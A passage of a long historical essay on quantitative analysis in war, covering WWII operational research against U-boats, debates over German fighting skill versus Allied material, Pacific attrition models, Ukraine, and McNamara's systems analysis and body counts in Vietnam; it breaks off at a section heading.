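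Breaking Enigma was also useless when the Germans stopped using their radios. As the front neared Germany in late 1944, German commanders could again rely on telephone and teleprinter lines. Allied commanders had grown so used to Ultra that they often paid too little attention to other sources. The Germans prepared their December offensive in the Ardennes under strict radio silence, and it took the Allies almost completely by surprise.

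## Operational research in the Second World War

The Admiralty could use decrypts to locate U-boats, but an aircraft that found one seldom sank it. Up to August 1941, only about 1 percent of British air attacks on U-boats had definitely destroyed one. The scientists who worked out why belonged to a new field, operational research, in which small groups measured how the armed forces used their existing weapons and suggested changes. Morse and Kimball (1951), who had both worked in the US Navy's group, describe the field's purpose in *Methods of Operations Research* as giving those in charge "a quantitative basis for decisions".

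In the simplest example, soldiers queued to clean their mess kits at two tubs for washing and two for rinsing. An analyst noticed that washing took three times as long as rinsing, so he suggested three tubs for washing and one for rinsing. Because washing had been the bottleneck, the line could in theory handle 50 percent more soldiers with no new equipment. On most days the queue disappeared.

The physicist Patrick Blackett became scientific adviser to Coastal Command, the part of the Royal Air Force (RAF) that protected shipping, in March 1941. In a note from that year, reprinted in the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), he wrote that staff officers often didn't know what their operations were achieving, so just collecting the figures was enormously important. The figures also needed careful handling. He imagined that technical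 experts had calculated weapon A to be 50 percent more efficient than weapon B, but that in action A had two successes and B had four, and he asked whether this proved B was better. It doesn't, because if crews used both equally often and the experts were right, B would still get at least four of the six successes about 18 percent of the time.

His colleague E. J. Williams found a way to check how well patrols were searching. The number of U-boats a patrol should see is the area it sweeps multiplied by the number of surfaced U-boats per square mile. If aircraft fly 1,000 hours at 120 miles an hour and can see U-boats across a strip five miles wide, they sweep 600,000 square miles. With ten surfaced U-boats per million square miles, they should see six. If they report only three, either the crews are missing some or the U-boats are diving before they can be seen. A sudden drop in the ratio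 of actual to expected sightings could also show that the enemy had found a way to detect the aircraft's radar.

### The size of a convoy

The Admiralty had to decide how many merchant ships should sail together. Large convoys were harder to manage and crowded the ports. According to Naval Gazing's *OR in the Atlantic*, the first analysis favored small convoys. But Morse and Kimball explain that U-boats sank about the same number of ships per attack whether the convoy was large or small. The proper measure was the percentage of ships crossing the ocean that were lost, and by that measure large convoys were much safer.

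*Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a chapter of a US Navy study of antisubmarine warfare, gives figures for 114 convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. The loss rates in the last column assume that the average convoy in each size range was at the middle of that range.

| Merchant ships in convoy | Escorts | Ships sunk per convoy | Approximate loss rate |
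|---|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 6.5 | 0.9 | 4.5% |
| 30–49 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 2.5% |
| 50–69 | 6.8 | 1.0 | 1.7% |

A ship in one of the largest convoys therefore ran little more than a third of the risk of a ship in one of the smallest. One reason is that a typical torpedo could cross only three or four columns of ships before it ran out of fuel, so columns beyond those gave the U-boat no extra targets. Large convoys were also attacked no more often than small ones, although they were somewhat easier to see. According to the study, losses were too few for complete statistical confidence, and large and small convoys may have differed in other ways.

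Another reason to prefer large convoys is that they need fewer escorts per ship. If ships keep the same spacing, the area of a convoy grows in proportion to their number, n, but its perimeter grows only with √n. In an example from The Strategist's *Graph of the week*, a convoy with twice the radius holds four times as many ships inside a perimeter only twice as long. Doubling the number of ships makes the perimeter √2 times as long, so the convoy needs only about 41 percent more escorts to guard it equally well. If two convoys with six escorts each combine, they need about 8.5 escorts instead of 12, and the navy can use the others to strengthen the screen or hunt U-boats. According to a review published by the Naval Submarine League, Blackett found the effect of convoy size in the statistics, and another analyst later explained it geometrically.

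In 1941 and 1942, each U-boat in an attacking group sank an average of 0.88 ships when the convoy had one to four escorts, but only 0.34 when it had 10 to 15. The US Navy study combines such effects and calculates that grouping ships in convoys of 90 instead of 30 would cut losses to about a tenth, with the same total number of escorts and aircraft. This gain is much larger than the one in the table, and it depends partly on curves the analysts drew from sparse data.

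Larger convoys also slowed shipping. Suppose each ship spends 10 days at sea and 15 in port, and larger convoys raise the time in port to 20 days. Each voyage then takes 30 days instead of 25, so the fleet carries about 17 percent less cargo. The delay would be worthwhile only if U-boats were sinking a great many ships.

### Depth charges

Aircraft attacked U-boats with depth charges, bombs that exploded underwater. Experiments suggested that the standard charge would sink a U-boat only if it exploded within about 15 to 20 feet of it, but aircrews usually set it to explode at a depth of 100 to 150 feet, or after a one-second delay. Williams found that in about 40 percent of attacks the U-boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds. These U-boats were by far the best targets, because the aircrew knew where they were, but a charge that exploded 100 feet down would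 do them little harm.

The share of attacks on visible U-boats that sank the target rose from 2 or 3 percent in 1941 to about 40 percent in 1944, roughly a sixteenfold improvement. Morse and Kimball attribute a factor of two to the change in depth setting. The rest must have come from other changes, including a more powerful explosive that became available in April 1942. The analysts had also pressed for such an explosive, but it had to be manufactured, and torpedoes and anti-aircraft shells had priority.

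The depth setting also shows why good advice can take a long time to have an effect. A paper of December 1939 had already pointed out how many U-boats were near the surface during attacks, and Coastal Command's own staff knew that these mattered most. Morse and Kimball describe the change as a simple adjustment that needed no substantial new equipment. But according to the Air Ministry, British charges could not explode at less than 100 feet in 1941, and a detonator that worked at 25 feet arrived only in July 1942. Williams's analysis made the case for a shallower setting much stronger, but the British could not get the full gain until they had the new detonator.

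### Patrol aircraft

In about 60 percent of the early sightings, the U-boat was already diving or had only its periscope above the water, so it had probably seen the aircraft first. RAF night bombers had black undersides, which stood out against the usually cloudy Atlantic sky. The sea reflects only about a twentieth of the light from the sky, so even a perfectly white underside would look dark from below, but less dark than a black one. By the end of 1941 the patrol aircraft had white undersides and sides. One group in Coastal Command had asked to paint its aircraft light blue before the research section existed, so the scientists deserve only part of the credit. The Air Ministry gives no figures for how much white paint increased sightings or sinkings.

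The evidence for the value of planned maintenance is better. Commanders liked to have many aircraft ready to fly, but mechanics have nothing to do on an aircraft that stands ready without flying. The scientists drew up a flying plan for No. 502 Squadron, which flew Whitley bombers on antisubmarine patrols. They added flights until one aircraft was always waiting for a mechanic, while an observer recorded the state of every aircraft each half hour. In three of the five months of the trial, the squadron beat its previous record for flying per aircraft by 61 percent.

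Most of this gain can be credited to the analysis, because the maintenance organisation hardly changed. But the trial involved only one squadron, results in the other two months were presumably less impressive, and sinkings do not rise in proportion to flying hours.

Coastal Command also wasted many flights because aircraft sent to protect convoys couldn't find them. In late 1941 a quarter of these aircraft missed their convoy, and more than 600 miles from shore 60 percent did. The scientists recommended that ships take bearings on an aircraft's radio signals and send the bearings back in short messages. They then studied why the method often failed and found mostly administrative causes, such as wrong codes and too few operators. By the last four months of 1943, fewer than 1 percent of the aircraft using it missed their convoy. Practice and training also contributed, and by then the worst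 of the battle was over.

### Looking for threefold gains

Morse and Kimball say that successful operational research usually improves results by "factors of 3 or 10 or more" (quoted in Liberty Corner, *hemibel thinking*, 2004; a hemibel is a factor of about three). They advise analysts to look for these gains first and to state each quantity to only one significant figure.

This rule partly reflects how much evidence is needed to detect an improvement. If 2.5 percent of attacks succeed, it takes about 300 attacks with each of two methods to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a threefold improvement. Detecting a 20 percent improvement would take about 17,000 with each, and a wartime analyst could seldom wait for that many.

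The rule also implies that existing practice was far from its best, even though the officers were experienced and had every reason to do well. People can therefore perform far below what is possible even in work that matters enormously to them, at least when the equipment is new and nobody has counted the results. But threefold gains may have been less typical than Morse and Kimball suggest. Their own examples include the twofold gain from depth settings and the 50 percent gain at the washing tubs, and people who write about a new field tend to choose its successes.

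Large gains on the same problem cannot continue for long, because a success rate cannot exceed 100 percent. If 2.5 percent of attacks succeed, a fortyfold improvement is possible, but at 40 percent the rate can rise only by a factor of 2.5. In early 1944 the Germans then made the problem harder by introducing the Schnorkel, a breathing tube that let U-boats recharge their batteries underwater. Radar could detect it at only about a third of the range for a surfaced U-boat, and hardly at all in rough seas. Analysts could work out when its exhaust would be visible, but aircraft sank fewer U-boats, and Coastal Command needed new detectors and weapons.

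Analysts could look for large gains in other fields. The American Operations Research Group began moving people to submarine and air operations in the Pacific in late 1943, according to its *ORG Summary Report* (1945). By autumn 1944, most of its work concerned problems other than hunting submarines. This shift is consistent with falling returns to work on hunting submarines, but the group attributed it to the Atlantic becoming less urgent.

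Adding staff did not always help. The research section at Fighter Command grew because it took on a great deal of routine statistical work, and the Air Ministry says it tended to lose its best research qualities as a result. Coastal Command's section never had more than about 25 members, six of whom were or became Fellows of the Royal Society. Its success is evidence for a high return to a few very able people with access to the right records, but we can't infer from it what another 2,500 people would have found.

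### Ships and aircraft per analyst

The Whitley trial gives one way to estimate the return. A squadron of 20 aircraft that flies 61 percent more does the work of about 12 extra aircraft. If ten such squadrons had made half that gain, they would have done the work of about 60 extra aircraft, or more than two for each member of Coastal Command's section. The number of squadrons and the size of their gain are assumptions, so the true figure could easily be several times smaller or larger.

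Clay Blair counts 272 ships sunk by U-boats in transatlantic convoys during the war. If every convoy had been twice as large from the beginning and losses per convoy had stayed the same, about 136 of those ships would have survived. The actual saving was much smaller, because the Admiralty adopted larger convoys only in 1943, after most of the losses. A tenth of the possible saving would be about 14 ships.

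Better use of aircraft also saved ships. Between August and December 1942, U-boats in contact with North Atlantic convoys torpedoed 1.75 ships a day on days without air cover and 0.60 on days with it, when aircraft made an average of four flights. If the two sets of days were otherwise alike, each flight saved about 0.3 ships.

All this work plausibly saved 10 to 100 ships. If about 50 analysts contributed, each saved between a fifth of a ship and two ships on average. Even a fifth of a ship is a very good return on one scientist's time, although the scientists could have saved none without the escorts, aircraft and crews.

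### Bombing German housing

In March 1942 Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, argued that bombing houses in Germany's larger towns could make about a third of the German population homeless by the middle of 1943. Sir Henry Tizard, who had led the main scientific committee on air defense before the war, thought Cherwell's estimate of the damage was about five times too high, and Blackett thought it was six times too high. They lost the argument, and the bombing of German towns increased.

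Cherwell was a physicist with his own statistical staff, so Churchill had to choose between scientists, and he trusted Cherwell. The question was also much harder to settle than the best depth for a depth charge to explode. Morse and Kimball note that analysts can study an operation scientifically because parts of it are repeated. Coastal Command could count hundreds of attacks on U-boats, but Cherwell was extrapolating from damage in British towns to a campaign far larger than any that had taken place. No one knew how homelessness would affect German war production or morale.

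The decision also affected the war at sea, because long-range aircraft used to bomb Germany could not protect convoys. Williams calculated what a force of these aircraft could do against U-boats crossing the Bay of Biscay, but the Air Ministry records powerful opposition from people who thought these patrols wastefully diverted aircraft from bombing. A few dozen more aircraft over the Atlantic in 1942 might have saved more ships than many of the scientists' tactical improvements did.

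Analysts sometimes had no chance to make their case. No one from the research section attended the meeting where Coastal Command decided to develop a 600-pound bomb to replace its depth charge, a decision the Air Ministry calls almost certainly a mistake. Even commanders who valued the scientists were uneasy about how far to extend their methods. Sir John Slessor, who led Coastal Command in 1943, called operational research "absolutely essential" but said that "strategy by slide rule" could never replace military judgment. Yet Weapons and Warfare notes that he had praised strategy by slide rule in his foreword to *O.R. in World War 2*, by Conrad Waddington, who had headed the Coastal Command section. After the war, systems analysis extended quantitative methods to the choice of weapons and strategies, for which there were far fewer past results to count.

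## German fighting skill against Allied material in the two world wars

Operational research helped the Allies get more from each ship and aircraft, but they also had more of them. Germany fought both world wars against coalitions with more people and industry, yet the Allies took over four years to defeat it in the first and almost six in the second. One explanation is that German units fought better than their opponents. If so, skill can replace some material, and a side that suddenly gained a hundred times as many planners might win a war before building any more factories.

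### How Dupuy scored armies

Trevor Dupuy, a retired American colonel, tried to measure fighting skill by comparing a battle's actual result with the result expected from each side's weapons and position. *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (Fain, 1977) describes the first step for 60 engagements in Italy in 1943 and 1944. Dupuy's analysts gave every weapon a lethality score and added up each side's scores. They then adjusted the totals for terrain, weather, season, mobility and whether the force was attacking or defending, and for morale or leadership when the records were good enough.

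Next they scored what each side achieved, based on the casualties it inflicted, the ground it gained and how fully it accomplished its mission. A side's combat effectiveness is this score relative to its calculated strength. Suppose a German force with a strength of 80 fights an Allied force with a strength of 100 to a draw. The Germans matched their opponents with 80 percent of the strength, so their relative effectiveness is 1/0.8, or 1.25.

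Dupuy's best-known summary was that 100 German soldiers were worth about 120 American or British ones. In his original scores for Italy in 1943, German forces were 1.2 to 1.3 times as effective as those of the Western Allies, according to an article by the researcher Niklas Zetterling reprinted in The Dupuy Institute's *Quantity Has A Quality All Its Own*.

Dupuy's model treated surprise separately. Complete surprise multiplied a force's combat power by about 2.2 and minor surprise by 1.1, and the effect faded over three days. He set these values by judgment, after comparing the model's predictions with real engagements, and never tested them himself. If they are roughly right, a deception that achieved complete surprise increased combat power several times as much as the German advantage in skill did, though only for a few days.

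### Errors in the scores

This method measures skill as whatever weapons and conditions don't explain, so miscounting weapons changes the skill score. Zetterling checked the data against German archives and found a large error. The database credited a single German division at Salerno with the equivalent of more than five battalions of extra artillery, but a German army map showed only one such unit south of Rome. For the engagements of September and October 1943, the database gave the Germans about twice as much artillery as they had. Because they had achieved the same results with less, Zetterling raised the estimate of their effectiveness to between 1.4 and 1.5.

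Counting guns also understated Allied firepower. American 155mm howitzers in Normandy each fired about 28 rounds a day in July 1944, while a German study of the Russian front gave 12 to 15 for similar German guns. These figures come from different campaigns, and doubling the shells fired doesn't double their effect, but allowing for ammunition would probably raise the German score further.

Other errors had made the Germans look too good. Christopher Lawrence, who replied to Zetterling for The Dupuy Institute, provisionally accepted the artillery corrections but pointed out that German reports left out lightly wounded men treated at divisional aid stations and returned to duty. By Allied standards, the reports missed about 17 to 20 percent of German casualties. Correcting this would lower the German score by a smaller percentage, because casualties are only one of the three parts of the result.

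The score for accomplishing a mission is also subjective. For example, the US 36th Division lost marks for failing to cross the Rapido river in January 1944, a task that may have been unrealistic for any division.

The sample was also unusual, since almost all the German divisions in southern Italy in the autumn of 1943 were mechanised or parachute divisions, which may have been better than the average German division. The American historian John Sloan Brown had raised a similar objection in the 1980s. Zetterling warns against exaggerating this bias, because several of the divisions were newly raised or had been rebuilt after Stalingrad or the defeat in Tunisia.

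The data do show that numbers and weapons were a poor guide to individual engagements. In Fain's analysis, even the fully adjusted strengths had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the casualty ratio, accounting for roughly 9 percent of its variation. Lawrence (2009), in *Comparing Force Ratios to Casualty Exchange Ratios*, plotted 628 engagements between 1904 and 1991 and found no clear relation between the ratio of troops and the ratio of losses. Skill could explain much of the remaining variation, but so could luck and the habit, mentioned earlier, of sending more troops against stronger positions.

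In *Fighting Power* (1982), the military historian Martin van Creveld compared the German and American armies to try to explain the German advantage. German commanders told their subordinates what to achieve and left them to decide how. German replacements usually trained together and joined their units in groups, while American replacements often arrived alone among strangers. Van Creveld relied on Dupuy's scores for the claim that the Germans fought better, so his book is not independent evidence of how large the advantage was. The German army also executed thousands of its own soldiers, and fear may have held some units together.

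Little of Germany's fighting skill came from having more planners. Leaving decisions to lieutenants and sergeants meant that more people were working out how to fight each battle, but it depended on long training and trust between ranks, which a larger staff could not have created in a few months.

### Allied and Axis resources

To match an enemy 20 to 50 percent more effective, the Allies would have needed 20 to 50 percent more strength in Dupuy's scoring, or only 10 to 22 percent more soldiers under Lanchester's square law. They had far more than either. The table gives GDP ratios from Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*.

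| Year | Allied GDP as a multiple of Axis GDP | Soviet GDP as a multiple of German GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 1939 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 1940 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 1941 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 1942 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 1943 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 1944 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| 1945 | 5.0 | 1.1 |

The figures cover only the great powers, without their empires. They also count the United States and the Soviet Union as Allies throughout, although neither was fighting Germany until 1941.

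The Allies had an even larger advantage in most weapons. Between 1942 and 1944 the two sides together built more than 400,000 combat aircraft, more than 200,000 tanks and nearly 9,000 major warships. The Allies built about two and a half times as many aircraft as the Axis, and about five times as many tanks and major warships.

Harrison divides the Second World War at about 1942. Before then, German and Japanese skill brought huge victories over richer enemies. Afterwards losses mounted on both sides, and the larger economies could replace theirs. But he thinks skill still made victory harder, because the British and Americans could not be sure of winning until they had built up a three-to-one advantage over the forces facing them.

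Germany and Japan also used their early victories to acquire resources. In 1942, the territory the Allies controlled, excluding China, had a 1938 output only about 1.1 times that of the territory the Axis controlled. But output fell wherever Axis armies arrived. According to Broadberry and Harrison, in *The Economics of the Second World War*, the economies Germany occupied were together about twice the size of its own but met less than 30 percent of its war spending. Germany extracted 30 to 40 percent of national output from France, the Netherlands and Norway, but much less from the eastern farmland it had expected to make it self-sufficient. Seizing other people's resources, as Cortés did in Mexico, was much harder when their economies depended on trade, fuel and willing workers.

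The Soviet Union beat Germany on the Eastern Front with a smaller economy. Harrison attributes this partly to how much of its economy the Soviet Union devoted to the war. Between 1940 and 1942 it moved 44 percent of its national output from civilian to military purposes, a larger two-year shift than any other great power made. It also received American supplies, its army became more skilled, and from 1943 Germany had to send more of its forces west.

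Material strength also depended partly on thinking. American and Soviet factories made a small range of standard weapons on assembly lines, while German industry relied on skilled craftsmen and kept changing its designs. When Germany began to adopt mass production in 1942 and 1943, output rose substantially. Britain had a smaller economy than Germany but made more of many types of weapon. With better management in 1940, German factories could therefore have made many more tanks and aircraft.

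The economic historian Adam Tooze puts more weight on physical shortages in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006). Germany lacked oil, food and foreign currency, and often had too little coal and steel for everything it wanted to build. Tooze thinks these shortages help explain why Hitler, who expected his enemies' lead in armaments to grow, gambled on attacking early.

### Weapons that never reached the battlefield

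The historian Phillips O'Brien doubts that battles between armies decided the Second World War. In a column for VoxEU, he reports that German ground forces received only about a third of the country's arms output. Tanks usually accounted for 5 to 10 percent of total output, and aircraft for half or more. The United States, Britain and Japan each devoted at least 70 percent of their arms output to air and sea weapons.

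O'Brien argues that Allied air and sea power destroyed more than half of the Axis's equipment before it reached a traditional battlefield. Attacks on ships and railways kept raw materials from factories, so Germany and Japan never built many of the weapons they had planned. Bombing also damaged the factories. The Axis lost other weapons on the way to the front, and by 1943 it was losing as many aircraft this way as in combat.

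Many of those aircraft crashed because their pilots had too little training. Germany and Japan were running out of fuel, so they cut new pilots' flying hours, and more good instructors could not have made up for the loss. The Allies' material advantage thus gradually reduced their opponents' skill.

Harrison (2015), in *World War II*, welcomed O'Brien's book as new and important. But measuring the war by equipment gives little weight to soldiers, and most German soldiers who died were killed in the east. The two explanations also overlap, because in 1943 Germany moved fighters home to defend its cities, which left its armies in the east with less air cover.

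### Attrition in the Pacific

The war between Japan and the United States is a simpler case, because ships did much of the fighting and historians can count them. Vandenbroucke (2024), in *On the Economic Mechanics of Warfare*, applies Lanchester's equations to the whole war, but lets both sides add new ships every month. He measures strength in tons of naval shipping. A side's attrition rate is the enemy tonnage that each ton of its ships destroys in a month. Japan started with 1.36 million tons against 0.89 million for the US Pacific fleet.

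Vandenbroucke takes American reinforcements from the records and fits Japan's monthly reinforcement and four attrition rates, one for each side before the battle of Leyte Gulf in October 1944 and one for each side from then on. With these five fitted numbers, the model closely follows the two sides' cumulative losses over 45 months.

A close fit was not especially hard to get, because cumulative losses can only rise and Vandenbroucke chose where to change the rates after looking at the data. He also required Japan's stock to reach zero in the last month, so we can't use the model to judge whether Japan was bound to lose. The rates also reflect more than skill. Japan's rate jumps from 1.3 to 29.3 percent after Leyte Gulf, partly because Japan turned to suicide attacks and flew more aircraft from land bases, which do not count towards its tonnage.

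In December 1941, the month of Pearl Harbor, Japan's attrition rate was 10.6 percent, eight times the rate that fits the next 34 months. Planning and surprise probably account for most of the difference, but Japan could not repeat the effect.

Vandenbroucke also calculates that if two countries devote the same share of output to weapons, one with a fifth of its rival's GDP needs a 25-fold advantage in quality, measured by attrition rate, to be level. The American economy was about five times the size of Japan's in 1941. The figure of 25 depends on the square law, which fits some battles but not others. If numbers mattered less than that law assumes, Japan would have needed a smaller advantage, but probably still a very large one.

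Japanese leaders knew they could not win a long war, and hoped that early American losses would persuade the United States to make peace. Vandenbroucke points out that American wealth worked against this plan too. Building more ships let the Americans sink Japanese ones faster and slowed the growth of their own losses. However few casualties the American public would tolerate, a larger economy would have delayed reaching that limit.

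### France in 1940 and the Western Front in 1918

Germany's victory over France in 1940 is the best case for skill outweighing material. By Harrison's figures, Britain and France, without their empires, together produced about 18 percent more than Germany and Austria in 1939. The Allies also had more tanks, although Germany had more modern aircraft. German armored divisions attacked through the wooded hills of the Ardennes, where the French expected no rapid advance, and reached the Channel in ten days. This cut off the best Allied troops, who had moved into Belgium. France signed an armistice six weeks after the attack began.

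The German plan depended on the French mistake of sending their main mobile reserve north. If the French had kept it behind the Ardennes, it might have stopped the German columns on the crowded roads. The campaign shows how much a good plan can achieve when the enemy makes such a mistake, but this one might well have failed against better-placed defenders.

In March 1918 Germany tried to win in the west before the American army arrived in strength. It had brought troops from Russia, which had left the war. Its gunners fired short, carefully planned bombardments, and small assault groups bypassed the strongest positions, leaving them for later waves. On 21 March the Germans broke the British front and advanced about 40 miles in two weeks, much farther than either side had managed in years of trench warfare.

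The attackers then outran their guns and supplies, while the Allies brought up reserves by rail. Four more offensives by July gained ground but did not force Britain or France out of the war. Germany lost hundreds of thousands of men in these offensives, including many of its best assault troops, and could not replace them. By that summer more than 200,000 American soldiers were landing in France each month. The Allies also had thousands of tanks, while the Central Powers built about 100 during the war. Germany asked for an armistice that autumn.

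German soldiers won the opening battles of their 1918 and 1940 offensives. In 1918 the defenders could retreat and recover, but in 1940 the first breakthrough trapped the main Allied force, so France fell before British output could grow much further or American industry could help.

Growth in the enemy's material can quickly cancel an advantage in skill. Suppose two sides start with equal material and one is 50 percent more effective, but the less effective side doubles its material every year while the other's stays the same. In Dupuy's scoring, the two sides are equally strong after seven months, or after about three if the advantage is 20 percent. A side that relies on skill therefore has a strong reason to attack early and to risk a lot on its first plan.

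### Biddle's tests

The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that the way an army uses its forces explains battles better than its size or equipment does. According to The Dupuy Institute, he sorted existing theories into those based on numbers, technology and the use of forces, and found that none had good empirical support. In his own theory, an army can survive modern firepower if it spreads out, uses cover, fires to suppress the enemy while its own troops move, and holds reserves well behind the front. An enemy with more soldiers or better weapons gains only a modest advantage over an army that does these things, but such an enemy can destroy an army that doesn't.

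Biddle tested this on battles whose outcomes theories based on numbers or technology should have predicted correctly. By those theories, the German attack of March 1918 should have failed, because the Germans had only a modest local advantage in numbers and few tanks, but it broke through. The British should have broken through in Operation Goodwood in July 1944, when three of their armored divisions attacked a much weaker German force after massive bombing, but the Germans had arranged their defenses in depth and stopped them.

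Biddle also used a computer simulation of a tank battle in the 1991 Gulf War, in which American troops destroyed an Iraqi force with hardly any losses. When the simulated Iraqis dug in properly and posted guards, American losses rose sharply, even though the Americans had the same advanced equipment. His statistical tests are less direct, because databases of battles record the number of soldiers but seldom how well they used cover or reserves.

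These results explain why one side takes ground and how many soldiers it loses, but not how long a country can keep replacing its losses. The attack of March 1918 fits Biddle's theory of battle and Harrison's account of long wars equally well.

These methods have been public for about a century, so a lack of knowledge usually wasn't what kept armies from using them. Soldiers need a lot of training to use them, and junior officers need freedom to make decisions, which a government that fears a coup may not allow. A state with millions of AI planners could find the right tactics quickly, but its army might still be unable to carry them out.

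### Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its economy was about nine times the size of Ukraine's. Russia expected to win within days, much as Germany had hoped to defeat its enemies before they could mobilize. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense institute, estimated that Russian troops outnumbered Ukrainian troops by 12 to 1 north of Kyiv. The Russians still failed to take the city and withdrew after about five weeks. Many of their units had learned of the invasion too late to prepare. They advanced in long, poorly supplied columns, which small Ukrainian groups and artillery attacked. Biddle's theory explains this outcome better than troop numbers or economic size.

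The long war that followed looks more like Harrison's second period. In 2023 Ukraine attacked with Western tanks and newly trained brigades, but Russian minefields and defenses in depth stopped it well short of its goals. Over the next two years, Russia advanced slowly, with very heavy casualties. Both sides depended heavily on how many shells and drones they could make or obtain abroad. Ukraine could not have kept fighting on this scale without foreign money and weapons, so comparing only the two countries' economies greatly understates Ukraine's resources.

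Drones have let Ukraine replace some of the artillery it lacks. In early 2025 the Royal United Services Institute estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. Much of their value comes from design and software, which engineers can change within weeks. But Russian engineers adapt too, by jamming radio links or guiding drones through fiber-optic cables. A successful design therefore has to be produced in large numbers before the enemy can counter it.

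## Quantitative management in the Vietnam War

The United States had far more weapons, analysts and computers in Vietnam than its enemies. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) reports that the United States dropped more than twice as many tons of explosives as it had in the Second World War, and about 500 pounds for every person in South Vietnam. The American goal was a stable non-communist state in South Vietnam that could survive without a large American force. American troops left in 1973 without achieving this, and North Vietnam conquered the South two years later.

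Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, staffed his office with analysts from RAND, a research organisation set up for the Air Force. His analysts worked mostly on which weapons to buy, and those who studied the fighting came to doubt the strategy. Critics still often blame the American defeat on quantitative management, because McNamara hired these analysts and had used quantitative management himself at the Ford Motor Company.

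### Choosing weapons

Before McNamara, each service largely planned its own forces. He introduced program budgeting, which grouped weapons by purpose and projected their costs several years ahead. Officials could then compare the Air Force's missiles with the Navy's missile submarines, since both existed to deter a nuclear attack. To make these comparisons, analysts used systems analysis, asking what each option would cost, how much it would achieve, and how much more the next billion dollars would buy.

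The economist Alain Enthoven ran this work. In an interview for the LBJ Library (1968), he recalled his frustration at RAND, where good studies "seemed to be ending up in the file". He joined the Pentagon in 1960 and became an assistant secretary in 1965, with his own Office of Systems Analysis.

The method worked well for nuclear forces. Enthoven and Smith (1971) calculate in *How Much Is Enough?* that 400 one-megaton warheads would destroy 76 percent of Soviet industry, and that 800 would destroy 77 percent. The second 400 would add almost nothing to the damage to industry, which gave McNamara a strong argument against buying more missiles. He also made expensive mistakes. To save money, he insisted that the Air Force and Navy share one new aircraft, the F-111, but the Navy's version was too heavy and Congress stopped paying for it in 1968.

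Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cost/Effectiveness* objected that the services had been collecting the same facts for years. But no service had much reason to use them to argue for a rival service's weapon. McNamara could compare the services' weapons and act on the results because he controlled the budget.

### The body count and the crossover point

In February 1966 McNamara and the Secretary of State gave General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, his goals for the year. One was to kill or disable enemy troops as fast as the enemy could replace them. Americans called this the crossover point. Beyond it, the forces of North Vietnam and of the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South, would shrink until they could no longer fight.

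The Americans had to count enemy dead to know whether they had reached their goal. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis 2009) explains why the counts were unreliable. Units guessed in thick jungle, counted some bodies twice and exaggerated. They also had a reason to count dead civilians as insurgents, because many commanders judged them by the total. In a 1974 survey of generals who had served in Vietnam, 55 percent called the kill ratio (enemy losses relative to American losses) misleading.

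Officials knew that the figures for enemy losses were too high. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 b*, part of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, reports the optimists' reply that the exaggeration was fairly consistent, so the trend was still informative. Consistently exaggerated figures can show whether losses are rising, but locating the crossover point, where losses exceed replacements, requires knowing their actual level. For example, if the enemy could replace 3,300 men a week and lost 3,000, but the Americans counted 4,000, they would believe that the enemy force was shrinking when it was growing.

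Even an accurate count could mislead. In Operation Attleboro, in late 1966, American aircraft dropped 12,000 tons of bombs and shells, and the Army reported 1,016 casualties in a Viet Cong division, about one for every 12 tons. The division withdrew towards Cambodia, and when the Americans left, the Viet Cong came back. Daddis points out that they had kept their political hold on the villages throughout.

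### Who started the fighting

Westmoreland's strategy assumed that more American troops would kill more of the enemy. In May 1967 Enthoven sent McNamara evidence against this. His analysts had studied detailed accounts of 56 firefights from the previous year. In 47 of them the enemy had chosen to fight, by ambushing the Americans, attacking their positions or waiting for them in prepared defenses. An Army study of other battles had found that the enemy started 88 percent of them.

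An enemy that chooses when to fight can largely control its losses, because it can avoid battle until it has recovered if they rise too high. Weapons and Warfare notes that the CIA made a similar prediction, because enemy units could retreat to Cambodia, Laos or North Vietnam. Hirshleifer expected superior strength to count for less in such conditions, where the weaker side has safe places to hide. General William DePuy, who led much of Attleboro, later admitted that the Viet Cong had been harder to find than he expected and had "controlled the battle better".

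Enthoven also worked out what would happen if the optimists were right. Another 200,000 Americans would raise enemy losses to about 3,700 a week, some 400 more than the enemy could replace. At that rate, it would take ten years to destroy the enemy's forces.

President Lyndon Johnson approved only about 55,000 of the extra troops Westmoreland wanted, so the analysis may have helped to limit the build-up. It did not change how the troops fought, and the Office of Systems Analysis had no authority over operations. In April 1967, Westmoreland had told Johnson that the enemy had probably reached the crossover point in most of the country. Nine months later, communist forces attacked more than 100 towns and cities in the Tet Offensive. They suffered some of their heaviest losses of the war, but at a time they had chosen. The office returned to the question in September 1968, and the Army sent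 comments the next month, according to the contents list of *A Systems Analysis View Of The Vietnam War*, a collection of the office's reports.

### Scoring the hamlets

Body counts were a poor measure of who controlled the countryside, so in 1967 the Americans and South Vietnamese started the Hamlet Evaluation System. At first, American advisers graded each hamlet from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). After two studies found that these grades did not always match conditions in the hamlets, a consulting firm designed a more objective version, which advisers began using in July 1969.

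Advisers and South Vietnamese officials now answered 169 questions about each hamlet, some monthly and some quarterly. A computer sorted most of the answers into 19 topics. For each topic, it started with all five grades equally likely and updated the probabilities with each answer using Bayes's rule. An answer that was three times as likely in an A hamlet as in a B hamlet, for example, tripled the odds of A against B.

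The computer then gave an A five points, a B four and so on, and calculated the average. A hamlet with a 52 percent chance of being an A and a 48 percent chance of being a B scored 4.52, which the computer rounded up to 5, an A. With the percentages reversed, it scored 4.48, which the computer rounded down to 4, a B. The computer combined the 19 rounded scores two or three at a time until it had one overall grade. Planners saw only this grade, so two almost identical hamlets could look quite different.

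The system looked more precise than it was. Its designers got the probabilities by asking officers how likely each answer was in each kind of hamlet. The officers disagreed widely, so the designers discarded the most extreme replies and averaged the rest.

### What the bombing did

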